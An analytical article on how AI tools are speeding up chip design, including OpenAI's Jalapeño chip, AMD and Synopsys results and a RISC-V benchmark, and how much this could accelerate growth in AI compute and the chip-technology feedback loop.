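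The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) lists the main results in 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026):

| Circuit | Improvement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A multiplier in Jalapeño | About 15% less cell area, result after one cycle instead of two | Confirmed in silicon |
| An adder in Jalapeño | About 15% less cell area, still two cycles | Confirmed in silicon |
| Jalapeño's vector unit | About 13% less cell area | Confirmed in silicon |
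| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less cell area | Confirmed in silicon |
| Blocks of AMD's flagship GPU | Up to 14% better PPA | Some changes sent for manufacture, others planned for later versions |
| Blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU | Single-digit percentage gain in PPA | Checked by AMD |

OpenAI began this work on Jalapeño in early 2025 with a model that is now far out of date. (雷峰网 names it as o3-mini, 凤凰网 as GPT-4o.)

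The AMD result is the most impressive, because AMD's engineers had already spent years improving those blocks. OpenAI estimates that less than five months of work achieved what would normally take about a year. AMD's decision to manufacture some of the changes is better evidence than the estimate, since a faulty block could force the company to pay for a respin.

The 14% is still hard to interpret. OpenAI hasn't broken it down into power, performance and area, and it is a best case for single blocks. If a block takes up 5% of a chip's area and shrinks by 14%, the chip shrinks by 0.7%.

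### Checking a circuit whose timing has changed

Changes like the one to the Jalapeño multiplier are also difficult to check. An ordinary equivalence check compares the logic between matching registers in the two versions. This doesn't work if the new multiplier has fewer registers and delivers its result a cycle earlier. The surrounding circuit may still read the product after two cycles and get the wrong value.

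Pauses cause subtler bugs. Suppose a new pair of numbers arrives at the multiplier before the next block can accept the previous product. In the old version, a register between the two stages might have held the waiting product. Without that register, the new product could overwrite it. A test of a million random multiplications would miss this bug if it never paused the next block.

Engineers use sequential equivalence checking for such cases. The software starts both versions from reset and tries to prove that they follow the same input and output rules for every permitted sequence of inputs. 雷峰网 notes that the proof can become too large to finish. An unfinished proof doesn't mean the circuit is wrong. OpenAI hasn't published which equivalence checks it used for each change.

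### OpenAI's processor benchmark

OpenAI also tested five of its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processors that use the RISC-V instruction set. The models had to make the existing RTL faster in one task and write a processor from a text specification in the other. The evaluation included 9,881 scored runs.

GPT-6.2 Astra, with about 112,000 tokens (pieces of text) per run, had the highest average score on both processors when improving existing RTL. On PicoRV32, it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. All five models did better when they started from the specification. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored just over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

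The score combines instructions per clock cycle on hidden test programs with a clock rate estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis program. A processor scores zero if it fails the functional tests or has more than 16 times the area of the original.

That limit is very generous. A processor four times as fast and 15 times as large would pass, though it does only about a quarter as much work per unit of area. For tasks that can run in parallel, 15 copies of the original would be far better. The clock estimate is also made before layout, so long wires could slow the real circuit. A model that starts from the specification can also leave out features of the original, such as performance counters, which makes its task easier. OpenAI acknowledges these problems and wants to add stricter limits on area, more required features and timing checks after physical synthesis.

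The benchmark is good evidence that newer models are better at restructuring a processor, but much weaker evidence that a chipmaker would want the result.

### A faster processor that became slower

A test can also mislead because it is too short. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) had AI agents develop a simple RISC-V processor into one that can handle three instructions at a time and run them out of order. The researchers set the goals and approved the work, while the agents wrote the RTL and tested it on an FPGA.

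One version had a better method for predicting branches. It needed fewer clock cycles than the previous version in a test with 10 iterations of CoreMark, a standard processor benchmark, but 9.98% more over 8,000 iterations.

The agents then measured each iteration separately in simulation. The new version used 2.62% fewer cycles from iteration 2 to 237, but it suddenly slowed at iteration 238 and used 10.29% more cycles from iteration 239 to 2,000. At those rates, the extra cycles cancel out the early savings at around iteration 300, so any shorter test would have favored the wrong design.

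The cause was in another part of the processor, which predicts whether a load (reading from memory) has to wait for earlier stores (writing to memory). After one wrong prediction, the predictor could make a load wait for all earlier stores. This prevented further wrong predictions, but the predictor updated only after wrong predictions, so it never corrected the unnecessary wait. Clearing the prediction after a mistake removed the sudden slowdown in a 400-iteration simulation.

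A functional test wouldn't have caught this, because unnecessary waiting doesn't change a program's results. The agents found it because the FPGA made a long run practical. For the final processor, the full test took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to prepare the design, compared with 3.9 hours in simulation.

The final processor scores 5.61 CoreMark per MHz, 12% more than the published figure for NaxRiscv, an open-source processor, but it uses about 2.3 times as many FPGA logic cells. The comparison is rough because the two designs ran with different memory and compiler settings. Still, the extra area would be hard to justify on a chip with many small processors.

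## What faster chip design would do to the growth of AI compute

AI now helps to design the chips that will run later AI models, so better design tools could speed up AI itself. The argument has four steps:

1. AI shortens whole chip projects, not just single tasks.
2. AI also makes the chips better.
3. Shorter projects and better chips both increase AI compute.
4. More AI compute leads to better AI, which designs still better chips.

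Each step is true to some extent. But a huge gain on one task can add very little to the world's total AI compute, so the size of the effect at each step matters.

### From a faster task to a faster project

Suppose a chip takes 30 months from specification to finished product, including 10 months of verification. Here is what happens if only verification gets faster:

| Verification | Whole project | Overall gain |
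|---|---|---|
| 2x faster | 25 months | 1.2x |
| 10x faster | 21 months | 1.43x |
| 50x faster | 20.2 months | 1.49x |
| Instant | 20 months | 1.5x |

Even the 50-fold gain that Synopsys reports for its verification agent would make this project only about 1.5 times faster. Raising the gain from 10-fold to 50-fold would save less than a month, while cutting 10% from the other 20 months would save two. In practice, verification overlaps with other work, so speeding it up could save even less time.

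Whenever Nvidia moves to a new manufacturing process, it has to redesign its 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said in a March 2026 conversation covered by PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised* that this used to take eight people about ten months. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one GPU. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, a genetic algorithm generates layouts and a reinforcement learning agent fixes their design-rule violations. The agent gets a reward for each violation it fixes and a small penalty for each step, so it learns to produce a violation-free layout quickly.

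NVCell saves 80 person-months of work, and its cells match or beat human designs in area, power and speed. But the GPU may not arrive ten months sooner, because Nvidia needs new cells only when it changes manufacturing process, and other engineers can work on the architecture and RTL while the cells are being designed.

Dally would like a model to design a new GPU in a couple of days without human help, but he says this is a distant goal. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* also reports that AI is "a long way" from designing chips without people. Verification is the longest stage at Nvidia, and Dally's team is still trying to shorten it with AI.

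In the same conversation, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also said that delays people hardly notice, such as the time a compiler takes to start, would hold up agents that work much faster than people (Computer Weekly, *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*, 2026). Chip design probably has the same problem, since an agent that writes a test in a minute may still wait hours for the simulation.

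### Do AMD's figures fit together?

AMD's results cover more of the project. The World Economic Forum selected AMD and Synopsys for an award program for their use of AI in chip design, and Synopsys lists these results for AMD:

- Productivity in design and verification approximately doubled.
- Time to signoff fell by half.
- Engineers explored 25% more design options.
- Overall design costs fell by a factor of five.

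The first two fit well. A team that does twice as much per month can finish the same work in half the time.

The fivefold cut in cost is much harder to explain. Doubling productivity can at best halve the cost of engineers' time, so all other costs would have to fall by more than a factor of five. Those include computers and software licenses, which AMD presumably needs more of if it explores more options. Perhaps the figure covers only certain tasks, or AMD compared two quite different projects. The halved time to signoff is more plausible, but it leaves out manufacturing, testing the first chips and any respin.

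Chip projects across the industry show no clear sign of getting faster. Most projects in Siemens EDA's 2026 survey were behind schedule. The survey's rate of first-silicon success was 5%, down from 24% in 2022 and 32% in 2020, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*. Siemens changed how it recruits participants in 2024, so the older figures aren't directly comparable. The 2026 figure is also based on few people, since 5% of the 320 participants who work on chips other than FPGAs would be 16.

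The survey is a good reason not to assume that faster tools are already getting chips finished sooner. It doesn't show that AI tools fail to help, because chips have become more complicated, and Siemens EDA doesn't attribute the decline to any single cause. A company that expects AI to save time may also set a tighter schedule and then miss it.

### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best-documented case of engineers designing a whole AI chip with a lot of help from AI. OpenAI (2026) reports that the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, and believes this is the fastest development of any advanced high-performance chip of its kind. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual time at 18 to 24 months, and often longer.

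The nine months started late, however. In ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), they run from the first RTL, and the architecture concept dates from late 2024. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, go back further, to the hiring of the team. Together, the accounts give roughly this schedule:

| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| First hiring and design work | Mid-2024 |
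| Architecture concept | Late 2024 |
| First RTL | About February 2025 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| Samples running AI models in the lab | By June 2026 |
| First, limited deployment | Planned for the end of 2026 |
| Most of the planned production | Late 2027 |

TechTime's figure of 18 to 24 months includes designing the architecture, so it is fairer to compare it with the 16 months from first hiring to tape-out. Sixteen months is still very fast, especially for a new team, but it is more than half the usual time.

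Getting from the first hiring to most of the production will take about three and a half years. If the stage from RTL to tape-out had taken 18 months instead of nine, the total would have been a little over four years. So halving that stage shortened the whole schedule by about 18%.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI, because there is no similar project without AI to compare it with. OpenAI credits its models, close work between its hardware and software teams, and Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon. Shan and colleagues also mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very good team. AI did make late changes easier, which is useful in itself. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's engineers made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL.

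Design work continued after the first silicon. Shan and colleagues report that by August 2026 a revised version was at the factory, with roughly 25% better performance per watt.

### A one-off gain or a faster rhythm

The effect of a better chip depends on how fast AI compute is growing anyway. *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year as of November 2026. Epoch AI's older estimate was 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes the surge after ChatGPT's release. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

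Now suppose AI makes every new chip 14% better. At 2.6-fold growth, this is worth

ln(1.14) / ln(2.6) × 12 ≈ 1.6 months.

The world would reach any given level of AI compute about seven weeks earlier, once the new chips had replaced the old ones. Improving a single block would save much less time. If a unit that fills 30% of the chip shrinks by 10%, and the designers use the space to add 3% more computing power, that would save about 11 days.

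A faster rhythm is much more valuable because its effect compounds. Suppose chip performance doubles every 24 months, and AI either adds a one-off 14% or shortens the doubling time to 16 months:

| | Yearly growth | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 24 months | 1.41x | 5.7x |
| The same, plus 14% once | 1.41x after the one-off gain | 6.4x |
| Doubling every 16 months | 1.68x | 13.5x |

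The 16-month cycle overtakes the one-off gain after about nine months. If the other contributors to AI compute, such as the number of chips, kept growing at their current rate, total growth would rise from 2.6-fold to about 3.1-fold a year.

But this rhythm doesn't necessarily come from shorter projects, because chip companies run several projects at once, with one team finishing a chip while another designs its successor. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the second generation of the chip was "deep in development" and the third was taking shape before the first had gone into use.

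If a company spaces its chip projects evenly, the time between releases is the project length divided by the number of teams. Three teams with 36-month projects can release a chip every 12 months. If AI cuts each project to 24 months, the three teams could release one every 8 months. The company could also keep releasing a chip every 12 months with only two teams. It may well prefer this, since every new chip needs masks, software and new server designs.

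Releasing chips more often also doesn't help much if each one improves less. Part of the gain in every generation comes from new manufacturing processes and faster memory, which faster chip design doesn't speed up. If these still limit chips to doubling in speed every 24 months, a chip released after 16 months will be about 1.59 times as fast as the last one, and yearly growth will still be 1.41x.

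Perhaps more importantly, shorter projects make it easier for designers to guess which AI models their chip will run, because they have to look 16 months ahead instead of three years.

### Wafers, packaging, memory and power

Better designs increase AI compute only if companies can manufacture the chips and supply them with power. An AI chip needs logic dies from an advanced factory, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to connect the two. All three have been in tight supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

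The main bottleneck has changed over time. In late 2024 and early 2025 it was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of both HBM and this type of packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. So AI companies could still outbid phone and laptop makers for logic wafers, but other buyers had little HBM or packaging for them to take.

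Smaller circuits should yield more chips from each wafer, but the saving is modest. According to Epoch AI, logic dies make up only 13–14% of the cost of AI chip components, while memory's share rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. Making the logic die 10% cheaper would cut component costs by about 1.4%. If memory is in short supply, smaller dies don't increase the number of finished chips.

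Designers can instead fill the saved space with more computing circuits. This makes sense for Jalapeño, whose main die is already about as large as the factory's machines can print. But the extra circuits help only when the chip isn't waiting for data. OpenAI says that reading a prompt mostly takes calculation, while writing the answer depends more on how fast the memory delivers data.

The argument for better circuits is stronger when power is the limit. Shan and colleagues write that data-center power, rather than money or floor space, currently limits OpenAI. Grid connections take longer to get than chips, so some operators install their own gas turbines. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the record power capacity for a single site doubling every 10 months.

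Suppose the logic uses half of a data center's power, and better design cuts the logic's consumption by 10%. The site then needs 5% less power for the same work, so it can do about 5% more work with the power it has. This gain requires no new power plant, though the operator still has to buy about 5% more chips.

Better architecture can achieve far more than this. In OpenAI's measurements, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated chip power as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. Across all AI chips, the same gain would equal roughly five to eight months of growth. The comparison somewhat favors Jalapeño, because Nvidia has since begun shipping a newer generation, Rubin. Shan and colleagues still put Jalapeño ahead of Rubin in output per megawatt and about level per dollar, using results that OpenAI supplied and partly demonstrated to them in its lab.

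OpenAI attributes most of this to designing the chip, memory, network and software together and moving less data. The circuits that AI shrank account for a small part of it. AI would therefore have a much larger effect if it became good at choosing architectures, which DSO.ai doesn't do.

For now, AI compute seems to grow mainly because companies buy more chips. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the number of Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% from the second to the third quarter of 2026, and their total computing power doubled. The shift to more powerful chips therefore raised the average computing power per chip by only about 21%.

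Chip purchases can't keep growing at this pace forever. Spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that a faster build-out would require dramatic economic changes. The leading AI companies can still grow faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total, but that also has a limit. If spending slows, growth in compute will depend more on better chips.

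### The chip-technology feedback loop

Better chips and better AI may be able to keep improving each other. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. Its authors work with Forethought, a research institute in Oxford.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training methods | Experiments and new training runs |
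| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Designing, making and installing new chips |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Building factories and their equipment |

Synopsys's tools belong to the chip-technology loop, but they cover only part of it, since better chips also come from better manufacturing processes.

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to have the shortest delays and chip production the longest. They call runaway progress from software improvements alone a software intelligence explosion. An "AI-technology" explosion adds better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion also adds more chip factories.

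OpenAI's models began improving Jalapeño's circuits in early 2025, and most of the chips will arrive in late 2027, so one round of the chip loop takes nearly three years. The software loop can be far quicker because better code can reach chips already in use, without any manufacturing. OpenAI also used AI to rewrite some of the code that runs on Jalapeño, and selected blocks ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts.

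For the feedback loop to sustain itself, each improvement also has to lead to another at least as large. Suppose AI makes one chip generation 10% better, and the extra compute produces AI that makes the next one 5% better. If the gains keep halving, the total levels off at around 20%. If each gain is instead 1.2 times the last, the gains grow from 10% to 12% to 14.4%. But if each round takes three years, chips would be only 41% better after nine years, about as much as AI compute now grows in four months.

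This example uses the small gains of today's tools, but Davidson and colleagues are writing about a time when AI can do the research itself. Both the gains and the delays could then be very different. An AI that designs a complete chip in days could test many architectures in simulation and send only the best one to the factory. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) examine whether each loop would then speed up, but they call the paper a rough research note and are less confident in its conclusions.

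The best-studied feedback loop is in software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's estimate that automated research would most likely compress three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, into one. It also explains that a loop can fizzle out when it runs into other constraints. For chips, those include shortages of memory, packaging and power, and the months a wafer spends in the factory. Returns also diminish, because a multiplier circuit can't keep shrinking by 15%.

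Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) points out that Jalapeño runs AI models but isn't meant for training them, so OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others for new models. This is another objection, but it is weaker than it looks because design agents need a lot of computing power just to run, and every Jalapeño that serves customers can free other chips for training.

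It's less clear that chip designers are short of computing power. Extra compute will help if they are mostly waiting for simulations, but not if they are waiting for the factory or for an engineer to review a change.

OpenAI describes another loop, which depends mostly on money. Better chips make its products cheaper and faster, which brings in more customers and revenue, and the revenue pays for more chips. This loop doesn't need AI to design anything. It also seems to be the stronger of the two at present, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling every year.
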